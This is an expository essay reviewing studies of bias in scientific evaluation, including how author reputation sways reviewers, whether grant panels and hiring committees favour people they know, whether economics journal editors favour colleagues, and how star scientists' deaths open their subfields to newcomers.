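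Suppose the quality of an author's papers varies around their average with variance *τ*². If a careful reading has an error variance of *τ*²/4, the reader should give the author's average a weight of 1/5 and their own impression of the paper 4/5. If a quick skim has an error variance of 4*τ*², those weights are reversed. For example, suppose two papers both strike the reader as a 6 out of 10, but one author's papers average 7 and the other's average 5. The best estimates are 6.2 and 5.8 after a careful reading, and 6.8 and 5.2 after a skim. Names therefore matter most when there are many submissions, little time and few other signs of quality.

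Such estimates can go wrong when several people judge the same paper. Four reviewers who skim it independently know more together than any one of them does, so the author's name should get a weight of only 1/2 in their joint verdict. But if each reviewer has already allowed for the name and the editor averages their scores, its weight stays at 4/5. In a small field where every reviewer knows the author's record, four favourable reviews may largely reflect the same reputation.

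Most of these studies don't show whether readers give names the right weight. In Huber's experiment, a name changed the verdict on a paper, but a famous author's record is some evidence that the work is sound. The higher marks for identical figures and tables do suggest that reviewers gave the name too much weight, because they could judge the figures and tables for themselves. An HHMI appointment also provides information about a scientist, since the committee consists almost entirely of members of the National Academy of Sciences. It may be sensible to take a second look at her recent papers after hearing of it.

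Simcoe and Waguespack used an idea from the economist Gary Becker to test directly whether chairs' names got weak drafts published. If so, the chairs' published documents should be worse than other people's. The researchers compared citations to 479 published documents. Patents cited the chairs' documents about as often as the rest. Academic articles did too in the simplest comparison, but they cited the chairs' documents less once the analysis included more controls. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that the names had been a useful guide to quality.

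This test compares averages, so a few outstanding documents by a chair can hide weak ones that were accepted because of the chair's name. The result also depends on who does the citing. Later IETF documents cited the chairs' work more often than other people's, but patents and academic articles did not. IETF authors may have been deferring to the chairs again, so a community's own citations are weak evidence that its best-known members deserve their standing.

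### Hiding names from reviewers

Huber and colleagues consider double-blind review a minimum requirement for an unbiased process, but their results suggest it would mainly remove the famous author's advantage. Inoua's paper did somewhat better when the invitation and manuscript named no author than when both named him, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Other evidence on blind review is mixed. *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) found that it reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped, and that reviewers of the same paper disagreed more when they didn't know who had written it. The researchers count this disagreement as a loss of reliability, but reviewers who know the author may agree more because they share that information, whether or not it makes their scores more accurate.

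*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covered 21,535 articles from 71 computer-science conferences. People new to a conference had a smaller share of its papers where reviewers could see authors' names, even after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. But organizers choose their conference's review policy, and those who want more newcomers may both hide names and recruit newcomers in other ways.

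Some publishers let authors choose whether to remove their names from submissions. IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, began urging authors to remove them at different times in different journals. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 of these journals and found that first authors with more citations were less likely to remove their names. If reviewers notice this pattern, they may start to treat a missing name as a sign that the author is not well known.

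## Do grant and hiring panels favour people they know?

Members of a grant panel often know the applicants, whom they may have taught or shared a laboratory with. Few of the reviewers in the experiment that put a Nobel laureate's name on a manuscript are likely to have known him. A panel member who knows an applicant may want her friend to win, but she may also know things that the application doesn't show, such as that the applicant's last experiment worked or that somebody else designed it. If connected applicants do better than others with similar records, either favouritism or this extra knowledge could be the reason.

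Many funders make reviewers with a conflict of interest leave the room. Whether this improves decisions depends on how much those reviewers knew and how biased they were.

### A model of bias and expertise

Suppose a reviewer's score for an applicant is her estimate of the work's quality, plus a bonus *b* if she is close to the applicant. Closeness also makes her estimate more accurate.

Clara and Dan are competing for one grant. The panel's best estimate of the quality of Dan's work is 5. The quality of Clara's work is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6 or 8, so a panel of strangers estimates hers at 5 too and tosses a coin. On average, the grant goes to work of quality 5.

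A fair reviewer who has worked with Clara and knows exactly how good she is backs her at 6 or 8 and Dan otherwise, so the average quality of the winner is (5 + 5 + 6 + 8)/4 = 6. If the reviewer gives Clara a bonus of 1.5, Clara also wins at 4, because 5.5 beats 5. She then wins three times out of four, which is unfair to Dan, and the average falls to 5.75. Banning the reviewer removes the bias and restores even odds, but lowers the average further, to 5.

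This result depends on how much strangers can learn from the application. If they can tell whether Clara's value is one of the lower two or one of the upper two, they choose as well as a fair friend would, with an average of 6. The biased reviewer's extra knowledge then doesn't improve the choice and her bias makes it worse, so banning her raises the average from 5.75 to 6.

There is a general condition for when a biased friend chooses better than a fair stranger. A reviewer who knows little about the applicants gives them all nearly the same estimate, while a well-informed one spreads her estimates out. Suppose the estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, and the alternative to funding an applicant is to fund someone of average quality. The expected gain from following the reviewer's advice is then *s*φ(*b*/*s*), where φ is the standard normal density. If the friend's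 estimates have standard deviation *s*₁ and the stranger's have *s*₀, the friend chooses better as long as

*b* < *s*₁ √(2 ln(*s*₁/*s*₀)).

A friend whose estimates spread twice as widely as the stranger's can add a bonus of up to 1.18*s*₁ before she does more harm than good. If her estimates spread only 10 percent more widely, the limit is 0.44*s*₁. A grudge does as much damage as a favour of the same size, because φ is symmetric. The same argument applies outside grants, for example to an economics editor who handles a colleague's paper.

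### Medical grants in the United States

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, estimated both effects at the NIH, using almost 100,000 grant applications. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Reviewers are more likely to cite good scientists, so simply comparing applicants they had cited with those they hadn't would be misleading. Li instead made use of the make-up of the NIH's committees, which each had 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who served for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two kinds had similar scientific records, but the permanent members had more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

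She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these large grants often propose work they have nearly finished, and they tend to publish it whether or not they win. Li therefore searched each applicant's papers from around the time of the meeting for ones that shared words with the application's title, and counted the citations to those papers.

Expertise should help strong applications and hurt weak ones, because a related reviewer can tell them apart. Bias should help both. Li found both effects:

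- Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent. This is a relative increase, so a 20 percent chance would become 20.6 percent.
- Committees' verdicts tracked quality over 50 percent more closely when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area.
- If the committees had treated these applicants as unrelated, losing both the bias and the expertise, the quality of the funded research would have fallen by 2 to 3 percent.

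The figures come from the 2013 draft. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded* (2017) puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3 percent.

An appendix to the article divides the applications into four groups by quality. In one version of the analysis, an additional related permanent member raised the chance of funding by 1.8 percentage points in the best group and barely changed it in the worst. Expertise alone would have lowered the worst group's chances, so favouritism may have offset this effect. The estimate for the best group is fragile, though, as it fell to 0.3 points under one of the other rules for matching papers to applications.

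The quality measure is also crude. At least three quarters of the applications, funded or not, had no citations to matched papers, so Li's results are mostly about whether committees spot the few proposals that lead quickly to well-cited work. In the draft, the 3.1 percent advantage equals the effect of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality, so measured quality had little influence on who won. Panels do have some ability to judge quality, however. In Li and Agha (2015), *Big names or big ideas*, which covered only funded NIH grants, a review score one standard deviation worse went with 15 percent fewer citations.

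A reviewer may cite an applicant for years without meeting her, so Li's estimates are more informative about shared research interests than about personal loyalty.

### Swedish reviewers who left the room

Two Swedish studies examined a more personal kind of tie. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, analysed 114 applications for 20 postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council. They had to go to court to get the reviewers' scores. They measured each applicant's output in "impact points", which weight each paper by how often researchers cite its journal.

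Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher for competence, on a scale from 0 to 4, than equally productive applicants without one. To make up the difference, an unconnected applicant needed 67 more impact points (95 percent interval 29 to 105), equivalent to about three more papers in *Nature* or *Science*. Men had an advantage of about the same size over women.

The council didn't let reviewers score applicants they had ties to, so the bonus came from the other committee members, who gave higher scores to applicants connected with a colleague. They may have been doing the colleague a courtesy, or expecting one in return when their own students applied.

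Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on later Swedish medical applications in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008). The advantage for men had reversed, and women now scored about 10 percent higher than men with similar records. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still received a bonus of about 15 percent.

Both studies relied on conflicts of interest that committee members declared, and Sandström (2011) notes that such studies are rare because the data are hard to get. If some members did not declare all their ties, the studies counted some connected applicants as unconnected, which probably made the bonus look smaller than it was. The bonus could also overstate favouritism. Committee members and the people connected with them tend to work at strong institutions, and if those applicants had better projects or training than their publication lists showed, part of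 the bonus was deserved.

Some funders let applicants suggest their own reviewers, which makes a favourable tie more likely. Jerrim studied this at Britain's Economic and Social Research Council and found that nominated reviewers were overly generous. Their scores did not correlate with those of independent reviewers, yet a positive review from one of them was strongly linked to winning the grant. The nominated reviewers seem to have favoured applicants without adding any expertise, although even a well-informed friend would often have disagreed with the independent reviewers, because reviewers' scores in these data correlated at only about 0.2 with one another.

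### Randomly drawn committees in Spain

Between 2002 and 2006, anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor in Spain had to pass a national exam before a committee drawn by lot from a pool of eligible evaluators. Two candidates could each have an adviser in the pool, but only one might have an adviser on the committee. Chance decided which, so a difference in their success can't be due to one having a better network.

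*The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) used these draws to measure how much ties to evaluators helped candidates. An earlier discussion paper by the same pair estimated that having a co-author or adviser on the committee helped as much as an extra standard deviation of research output. A weaker tie, such as an evaluator who had sat on the candidate's thesis committee, helped about a quarter as much.

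In their 2012 draft, candidates promoted with the help of a weak tie went on to publish more than other promoted candidates, while those promoted with a strong tie had worse research records before and after the exam. The published article likewise concludes that bias outweighs any gain in information when the evaluator is the candidate's adviser, colleague or co-author.

In the model's terms, acquaintances seem to have given candidates a small bonus and had useful knowledge about them, while advisers seem to have given a bonus too large for their knowledge to offset. This is the clearest evidence that the strength of the tie matters, but it uses research output as the measure of a good professor. A department might reasonably promote a colleague who teaches well and runs the degree programme, and that would look like favouritism if judged by publication count.

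Seeing how people turn out also takes years, and promotion itself may change what they do. Bramoullé and Huremović (2017) found a way to separate favours from information using only what was known when the decisions were made. Suppose 90 percent of unconnected candidates with strong CVs pass, and 10 percent of those with weak CVs. An evaluator with private knowledge of the candidates will sometimes reject someone who looks good on paper and pass someone who doesn't, so the rates for connected candidates might be 80 and 20 percent. To an outsider who sees only the CVs, these decisions look more random. If the evaluator also does favours, both rates rise, perhaps from 80 and 20 percent to 90 and 35 percent.

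This is consistent with Li's test, in which expertise made decisions follow quality more closely. Li compared decisions with how the work turned out, whereas this method compares them with the record that everyone could see. An expert's decisions should follow the outcome more closely and the visible record less closely. Bramoullé and Huremović applied the method to the Spanish exams and found that both favours and information affected decisions, which agrees with quality measures collected five years after promotion.

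### Closeness of ideas

Reviewers can also favour proposals from strangers who share their school of thought. The sociologists David Travis and Harry Collins sat in on grant committees of Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council and described this preference in *New Light on Old Boys* (1991). They called it cognitive particularism and distinguished it from the familiar complaint that reviewers favour people from their own institutions.

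Travis and Collins thought that cognitive particularism, where reviewers favour their own school of thought, mattered more than favouritism towards their own university. When reviewers favour applicants from their own university, the money goes to different people, but they may well do much the same kind of science. If most reviewers belong to one school of thought, a rival approach may get no money anywhere, and the direction of the field changes. Conflict-of-interest rules won't prevent this, because the reviewer has nothing to declare. She may sincerely, and perhaps correctly, believe that the other school is wrong.

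Their evidence comes from observed committee discussions, which can show that such reasoning occurs but not how often it decides a grant. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2018) quantified something similar in *The sociology of scientific validity*, using reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*. The journal asks reviewers to judge only whether the work is valid, not how important it is. They measured distance in co-authorship steps, so two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, and two who only share a co-author are two steps apart.

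Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers scored manuscripts about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer the reviewer was to the authors. The difference also appeared between distant and very distant reviewers, who had little to gain from favouring the authors. The researchers therefore attribute much of the difference to disagreement between schools of thought, and conclude that excluding closely connected reviewers won't remove it.

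That is plausible, but distance in a co-authorship network isn't a direct measure of disagreement. A distant reviewer may also be less familiar with the method and mark the work down because she can't tell whether the authors used it correctly, which would be a lack of expertise rather than a bias against a school of thought.

By contrast, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*, found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Evaluators also marked down highly novel proposals. The experiment took place within a real grant competition at a leading research university, where 142 evaluators each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without seeing the applicants' names.

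So reviewers can score a proposal lower when it is close to their own area. Boudreau and colleagues think this happens because experts notice more of what could go wrong with such a project, while outsiders miss the problems and give it the benefit of the doubt. They found that the pattern didn't fit self-interest, such as wanting to hold back competitors.

The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the *PLOS ONE* reviews, although it comes from a single competition. Such experiments are still scarce. Boudreau (2026) reviews the published ones in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* and describes causal research on peer review as limited.

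The two results may both be right. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness of topic, and two people who study the same topic can belong to opposing schools. The applicants' names were also hidden, so reviewers couldn't reward a friend or an ally. A reviewer might be hard on the details of a proposal in her own area but still think the panel should fund that kind of work when she knows whose it is.

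### When every reviewer knows the applicants

The NIH can usually replace a conflicted reviewer with another specialist, but a small field may not have one. Suppose five reviewers sit on a panel, and each has been the adviser, colleague or co-author of a quarter of the applicants. If these ties are spread at random, the full panel can judge only about 24 percent of the applications, but nearly every application has at least one eligible reviewer. Now suppose the conflict-of-interest rule also excludes acquaintances, and each reviewer knows three quarters of the applicants. About 24 percent of the applications then have no eligible reviewer.

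The Spanish results suggest that a small field should exclude reviewers with strong ties to a candidate but accept those with weak ties, since acquaintances seem to have improved the choice of professors. This won't remove all the favouritism, because in Sweden the connected reviewers had already stepped aside and their colleagues on the panel still gave the applicants they knew a bonus. Reviewers in a small field are also likely to meet again on the next panel with their roles reversed, which gives them more reason to favour one another's students.

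Bringing in reviewers from neighbouring fields would weaken that incentive, but the loss could be greater than Li's 3 percent. The remaining reviewers on the NIH committees would still have been experts in a related area of medicine, whereas a small field might have to ask people who have never worked on its problems. It is hard to predict whether these outsiders would distrust the field's methods, as the *PLOS ONE* reviews suggest, or overlook its weak points, as the evaluators in the university experiment seem to have done.

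Favouritism may also matter less among insiders than it seems. If they all have about the same tie to the panel, they all get the same bonus and their ranking doesn't change. The favouritism then harms only applicants whom nobody on the panel knows.

Applicants the panel doesn't know are at a disadvantage even if the panel is fair. Suppose it funds only applicants it rates 7 or above. It will fund Clara if it knows she is an 8, but it will turn down an equally good stranger if it has too little evidence to rate her above 5. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't help the stranger, because the panel still wouldn't know how good she is. A small trial grant might help, since it would give the panel some of her work to judge.

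Some people whom the panel doesn't know may never apply. Li told the American Economic Association that a minority student or a student at a rural institution who sees a "very clubby" field may decide not to enter it. She also said in Love's article *When the Experts Are Biased* that researchers who expect a panel to be biased against them may put less effort into their research and applications. Li's estimate of what the NIH would lose by excluding close reviewers leaves out both effects, because it compares only applications the committees received.

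## Do leading economics journals favour their editors' colleagues?

Journal editors, like grant reviewers, may have inside knowledge of a friend's work and may also want to do the friend a favour. Economists have studied this closely in their own journals, which are well suited to such research because a few journals matter a great deal to careers, their editors change every few years, and the front pages of old issues name them.

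### Five journals and the people who run them

Economists call five general journals the "top five": the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. Two of them have a home university, the University of Chicago for the *Journal of Political Economy* and Harvard for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

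Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, analysed the job histories of economists whom the top 35 American departments had hired on the tenure track, the route to a permanent post. Papers in the top five journals strongly influenced whether these economists got tenure and how soon. Some of this effect may reflect merit, since people who publish there may also be better economists in other ways. But Heckman and Moktan found that a substantial share of influential papers appear in other journals, so a department that relies on the top five will overlook some good people. An editor of a top-five journal therefore has some say in who gets tenure at other universities.

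The editors come from a small number of institutions. Colussi (2015), in *Social Ties in Academia*, cites figures showing that in 1995 thirteen American universities supplied about 39 percent of the editors of the 30 most cited economics journals but only about 22 percent of the authors. Ductor and Visser (2023), in *Concentration of power at the editorial boards of economics journals*, followed 6,192 board members of 106 journals from 1990 to 2011. They found that a few institutions and individuals held much of the power, especially at the more prestigious journals. Journals whose editors served longer also tended to have less impact, though this may be because declining journals have trouble finding new editors.

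Simon Angus and colleagues, quoted in the Marginal Revolution economics blog post *Where do economics journal editors live and work?* (2020), give more recent figures. More than half of the journals they considered had over two thirds of their editorial power in the United States. California, Massachusetts and Illinois each had more editorial power than Asia, South America, Africa and Australasia combined.

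None of this proves favouritism. If most of the best economists work at a few universities, a fair search for editors will find most of its candidates there.

### When a colleague becomes editor

In *Networks and productivity*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014) used changes of editor to get around this problem. They collected more than 50,000 articles from 30 economics and finance journals. Harvard, for example, had an editor at *Econometrica* from 1989 to 1992 and from 1996 to 1999, but not in between. If Harvard's economists published more there while a colleague was editor, the department's general strength can't easily explain it.

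Departments and journals also change over time, so the researchers compared several journals at once. For example, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had an editor at the *American Economic Review* in 1983 but none at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, so they compared UCLA's output in the two journals that year, adjusting for each journal's size and UCLA's usual success at each. Because papers take time to appear, they assumed that whoever was editor two years before publication had handled the paper.

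According to Brogaard and colleagues' 2012 draft, a department published on average 0.35 papers a year in a given journal, and nearly twice as many when one of its members was editor, an increase of about 0.33 papers after controls. Without the controls the increase was 1.4 papers, so more than three quarters of the raw gap came from differences such as editors working at strong departments. The remaining increase began around the time of the appointment and mostly disappeared soon after the editor left. For the top five journals alone, it lost statistical significance once all the controls were included.

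Ductor and Visser (2022), in *Network effects or rent extraction?*, point out that a department's output includes the editor's own papers. Across the 106 journals they studied, a department's output in a journal rose from about 0.53 to 0.69 papers a year when one of its members joined the board, and the board member wrote or co-wrote 73 percent of the additional papers. The number of papers that the board member had no part in writing rose by only 11 percent, and that increase didn't show until the seventh year. In 28 of the 30 journals that Brogaard and colleagues had studied, board members wrote or co-wrote essentially all of the additional papers.

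The two studies define editors differently. Ductor and Visser also counted associate editors, who mainly referee papers and can do less for a colleague. But their estimates imply that even when a department member became a full editor, there was an increase of only about 22 percent in the papers that colleagues wrote without any board member.

The 2012 draft mentions in passing that leaving out the editors' own papers changed virtually nothing. That is hard to reconcile with Ductor and Visser's results, although their data cover a shorter and more recent period. I find their account more convincing because they give separate estimates for papers where one of the authors is a board member and papers where none is, so I doubt that having a colleague as editor doubles an author's chances of publication.

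Colussi looked at more personal ties, using the CVs of 2,015 authors to find how each was connected to the 42 people who edited the top five journals, excluding the *Review of Economic Studies*, between 2000 and 2006. While a scholar was editor, the people connected to him published about two more papers in three years. His former doctoral students and people who had worked in the same department benefited, but past co-authors and classmates from graduate school did not. Papers by colleagues were also longer and more likely to appear first in an issue.

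### Papers that never reach a referee

As with repeat grants, part of the gap may come from who submits, because a department may send more of its work to a journal once a colleague becomes an editor there. Counts of published papers can't rule this out, because they don't include rejected submissions.

In *Clubs and Networks in Economics Reviewing*, Carrell, Figlio and Lusher (2024) examined decisions on submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*, a respected journal outside the top five. The journal's editors reject many papers without sending them to a referee (desk rejection). Authors were more likely to avoid desk rejection if they had attended the same doctoral programme as the editor, had worked with the editor, were close to the editor through co-authors, or belonged to the same programme of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large American research organisation.

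Referees also gave better recommendations to authors from their own doctoral programme or a former workplace. A well-connected author may therefore benefit twice, first when the editor decides whether to send the paper to referees and again when a referee reads it. This is especially likely if the editor picks referees from the same circle.

The first of these advantages, a lower desk rejection rate, was modest. Ductor and Visser report from an earlier version of the study that the rate was 4.6 percentage points lower for authors who had ever been the editor's colleagues, when the average was 37 percent. If we take the average as the rate for everyone else, 67.6 percent of colleagues' papers reach a referee, compared with 63 percent of other authors' papers. If both groups were treated equally after that, colleagues would have about 7 percent more publications per submission.

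### The citation test

An editor who sends more of their colleagues' papers to referees may be favouring those colleagues or may know which of their papers are good. To tell these explanations apart, economists look at how often other researchers later cite the papers.

Researchers compare citations to papers that appeared in the same journal at about the same time, some by authors with a tie to the editor and some by authors without one. They adjust for differences between the authors, because an editor's friends tend to work at good universities and would get more citations anyway. If the connected papers still receive more citations, the editor may be using personal knowledge to find good work. If they receive fewer, the editor may be accepting weaker papers from people he knows.

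David Laband and Michael Piette's *Favoritism versus Search for Good Papers* (1994) was an early study of this kind, based on papers from the mid-1980s. According to Colussi, it concluded that favouritism helped editors find high-quality papers.

Brogaard and colleagues use a model to explain why a better-informed editor would publish more of his colleagues' papers, instead of just choosing better ones among them. Suppose a routine paper has a quality of 5, and any editor can see that. A daring paper has a 20 percent chance of being a breakthrough with a quality of 10, and is otherwise worth nothing. If an editor's judgement of daring papers is right 90 percent of the time, a daring paper he likes has a 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) = 69 percent chance of being a breakthrough. Its expected quality is 6.9, so he should publish it ahead of a routine paper.

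If his judgement is right only 70 percent of the time, the chance falls to 37 percent and the expected quality to 3.7, so he should choose the routine paper. More generally, let *p* be the chance of a breakthrough, *Q* its quality and *q* the quality of a routine paper. The editor should publish daring papers that he likes only if his judgement is right more often than

*q*(1 − *p*)/(*p*(*Q* − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)),

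which is 80 percent in this example. An editor who can judge his colleagues' daring papers but not those of strangers will publish more of his colleagues' work, and the journal will be better for it, without any favours.

The citation results partly fit this account. In the 2012 draft, papers by editors' colleagues or past co-authors received 35 to 43 percent more citations than other papers. The advantage shrank to about 9 percent, and nearly disappeared in the top five journals, when the researchers controlled for the leading authors' identities, in effect comparing an author's connected papers with the same person's other work.

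Colussi found that papers by an editor's former students received over 27 percent more citations when that editor was in charge. He found no significant difference for the other ties. He suggests that editors may have improved some of these papers and held others to a lower standard, so that the two effects cancelled out.

Ductor and Visser instead compared a department's papers in years when it had someone on a journal's board with its papers in the same journal in other years. They found no clear change in citations to colleagues' papers, and so no sign that board members had discovered good work or let weak work through. In one alternative analysis, though, a department's papers generally received fewer citations when one of its members became a full editor.

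The papers that board members wrote alone clearly did worse while their author was on the board, receiving between a fifth and a quarter fewer citations, although the number of such papers doubled. Ductor and Visser ruled out shorter papers and editorials as the explanation, and conclude that board members take advantage of their position. There may still be an innocent explanation. Board members' output in the journal starts to rise three or four years before they join, and if journals recruit people after an unusually successful period, their later papers will tend to be less successful anyway.

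Carrell and colleagues found some evidence that papers in the *Journal of Human Resources* received fewer citations when author and editor had closer ties, which points towards favouritism. Their study also looked at how the papers got into the journal.

### Why more citations don't rule out favouritism

Even if citations measure quality perfectly, the test can miss favouritism because it compares averages, which can hide weak papers. The comparison of internet standards by chairs and other authors has the same problem. Suppose an editor publishes strangers' papers if he expects at least 30 citations, but requires only 20 from colleagues. Strangers send him papers that will get 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 citations, and his colleagues, who work at a better university, send papers that will get 20, 40, 60 and 80. He accepts three of the strangers' papers, which average 40 citations, and all four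 of his colleagues', which average 50. His colleagues' papers look better on average, but he published one with 20 citations and rejected a stranger's paper that was just as good. Adjusting for the authors' past work reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Citations may also depend on the same network as the editor's decisions. An editor's colleagues know many people who write and referee papers, and those people may cite the colleagues' work because they heard it at a seminar or want to please the editor. The studies of newly honoured scientists suggest that readers also pay more attention to familiar names.

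Brogaard and colleagues checked some of these possibilities. Connected papers were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to open an issue, and opening papers received about 50 percent more citations than others. This could mean that editors put their friends' papers where more people would see them, or that they put the best papers first. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers looked at papers that shared an issue with a very successful opening paper. These papers received about 8 percent more citations than other papers, presumably because readers came across them by chance. If editors were trying to raise their friends' citation counts, they might have placed connected papers in these issues more often, but they did not.

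Another check was less informative. The researchers removed citations from the editor's own journal and, separately, authors' citations of their own work, and the results hardly changed. But an average paper had about 33 citations, of which fewer than 2 came from the same journal and about 1 from its own authors. Most of the other 90 percent or so could still come from people in the same circle who publish elsewhere.

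Such ties would usually raise a paper's citation count, so a low count is stronger evidence of favouritism than a high count is evidence against it. The 9 percent citation advantage in the 2012 draft could reflect better papers, better-known authors or both. The lower counts for board members' own papers are harder to attribute to network ties, because serving on the board should have made those members more visible. The case for favouritism is therefore stronger for editors' own papers than for their colleagues' papers.

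### Unfair decisions and narrower research

As with grant panels, authors the editor doesn't know can lose out even when the editor is fair. In the model of daring papers, the editor rejects these authors' papers because he can't judge them well enough, and a single rejection may keep an author from getting tenure.

There is fairly good evidence that ties affect how editors and referees treat authors, at least at the *Journal of Human Resources*. The evidence for the top five economics journals is less consistent. Colussi found gains for editors' colleagues and former students, while Brogaard et al. found no clear effect in their strictest comparison.

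The evidence that editors' ties also narrow the topics and methods of economics is much weaker. Heckman and Moktan argue that relying on the top five journals encourages careerism over creativity. Ductor and Visser cite them as arguing that authors have good reason to court editors and to write follow-up papers, which are easier to judge than original ones. That is plausible, but it concerns authors' incentives. To show narrowing, a study would have to compare the topics and methods in a journal before and after its editors changed.

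Citation counts are of little use for judging whether editors favour their colleagues. A paper on a neglected topic gets few citations partly because few people work on it. If editors reject such papers and publish their colleagues' work on popular topics, the colleagues' papers will be cited more, and the editors will seem to have chosen well.

In the model, ties can even lead a journal to publish more daring work, because the editor accepts papers that someone who didn't know the author would have rejected. But these papers all come from the editor's own circle. A new editor from elsewhere could recognise daring work by different people, so it matters how often editors change and whether their successors come from the same few universities.

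Ductor and Visser suggest that journals stop considering papers by their own board members. This rule would prevent the clearest abuse and might discourage people from sitting on several boards at once, but some good economists would probably refuse to serve. The economist Angus Deaton proposed term limits for editors in 2017. In 2022 Erzo Luttmer, who was about to become editor of the *American Economic Review*, emailed everyone who had submitted a paper in the previous five years and asked them to nominate editors and board members, hoping to find candidates whom the journal's existing team didn't know.

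## Do eminent scientists keep newcomers out of their fields?

Some researchers may never try to enter a field because one eminent scientist already dominates it. They don't appear in studies of grant applications and submitted papers, but if there are many of them, more outsiders should start publishing in the field once that scientist is gone.

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Researchers who tested whether older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories found little evidence that they are. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looks instead at ordinary biomedical research. It compares subfields that lost a leading scientist with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

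### Subfields with and without a death

The study began with 12,935 "stars", about 5 percent of American academic life scientists, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

Azoulay and colleagues wanted to see how collaboration and citation changed, so they defined subfields by what papers were about. They started with the papers from each star's last five years that listed the star as last author, which in the life sciences is usually the head of the laboratory. For each of these papers, they used an algorithm in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to find others with similar words in their titles and abstracts and similar keywords assigned by professional indexers. Each set of similar papers counted as one subfield.

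Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and therefore 12 subfields. For one paper, on how yeast forms spores, the algorithm found 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields, which averaged about 76 papers each by the time the star died. A subfield here is closer to a single research problem than to a discipline.

For each of the dead star's papers, the researchers looked in the same journal and year for papers with similar numbers of authors and citations by living stars of about the same age. One match for Herskowitz's paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. They then built a subfield around each match in the same way, which gave them 31,142 control subfields.

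Studying deaths is useful here because a scientist's death rarely depends on how the research is going. A scientist who retires or changes topic may be leaving a field that has run out of good problems, in which case the field's later decline would be weak evidence of her influence. A challenge from rivals might conceivably cause a heart attack, but the results hardly changed when the researchers excluded stars who had died of one.

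The study compares changes over time. If *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the yearly numbers of papers in the affected subfields before and after the death, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are those in the control subfields, the effect is

(*T*₁/*T*₀)/(*C*₁/*C*₀) − 1.

Suppose the number falls from 100 to 80 in the control subfields but only from 100 to 87 in the affected ones. The effect is then 87/80 − 1, an increase of about 9 percent, even though both numbers fell. The real data are similar. Activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, so the "surge" that Azoulay and colleagues describe is a slower decline in the affected subfields. Their full model also adjusts for the calendar year and the age of the subfield.

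### Who stopped publishing and who started

After a star's death, the number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the control subfields. The number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2.5 to 15 percent. Co-authors had produced only about 11 percent of the papers, so the total rose by an estimated 5.2 percent, which could be due to chance.

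These totals leave out the star's own papers. The star had been an author of about 15 percent of the papers in an average subfield, so including the star's papers would probably turn the overall gain into a loss.

The additional papers were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published 38 percent more papers that were among the most cited 1 percent of their year, 26 percent more in the next 4 percent, and 13 percent more in the rest of the top quarter. The number of less cited papers did not clearly change. Before the death, non-collaborators had published only about one top-1-percent paper per subfield, so the 38 percent increase started from a very small number.

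Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They tended to be experienced scientists from other areas rather than the beginners Planck's remark would suggest. The star's established competitors did not publish more.

The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited none of the subfield's other work rose by 14 percent, while the number that cited some of it did not rise. Some of these authors may not have thought they were entering the star's field, since a paper can use the same words as the star's papers and still belong to a different research community.

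In the study's appendix, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14 percent when the star had died after a long illness, but by only 3 percent after a sudden death, which is well within the range of chance. Sudden deaths are the better test, because a star who knows she is dying can prepare successors. However, non-collaborators' papers in the top 5 percent by citations rose by similar amounts after both kinds of death, between 24 and 40 percent. The evidence for an increase in outsiders' highly cited papers is therefore stronger than the evidence for an increase in their papers overall.

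The overall estimate also depends on the method. It falls to 5 percent and is no longer statistically significant if each affected subfield has only one control. It rises to 28 percent if all of a star's subfields are counted as one.

### Whether the stars had the power to block

A star could keep newcomers out by rejecting their grant proposals or papers. But only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before their death, and another three had edited a journal. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results. The count of editors may be slightly low, because when the researchers checked 50 stars who had published no editorials, they found that one had been an editor. Even so, far too few stars held these positions to explain the pattern.

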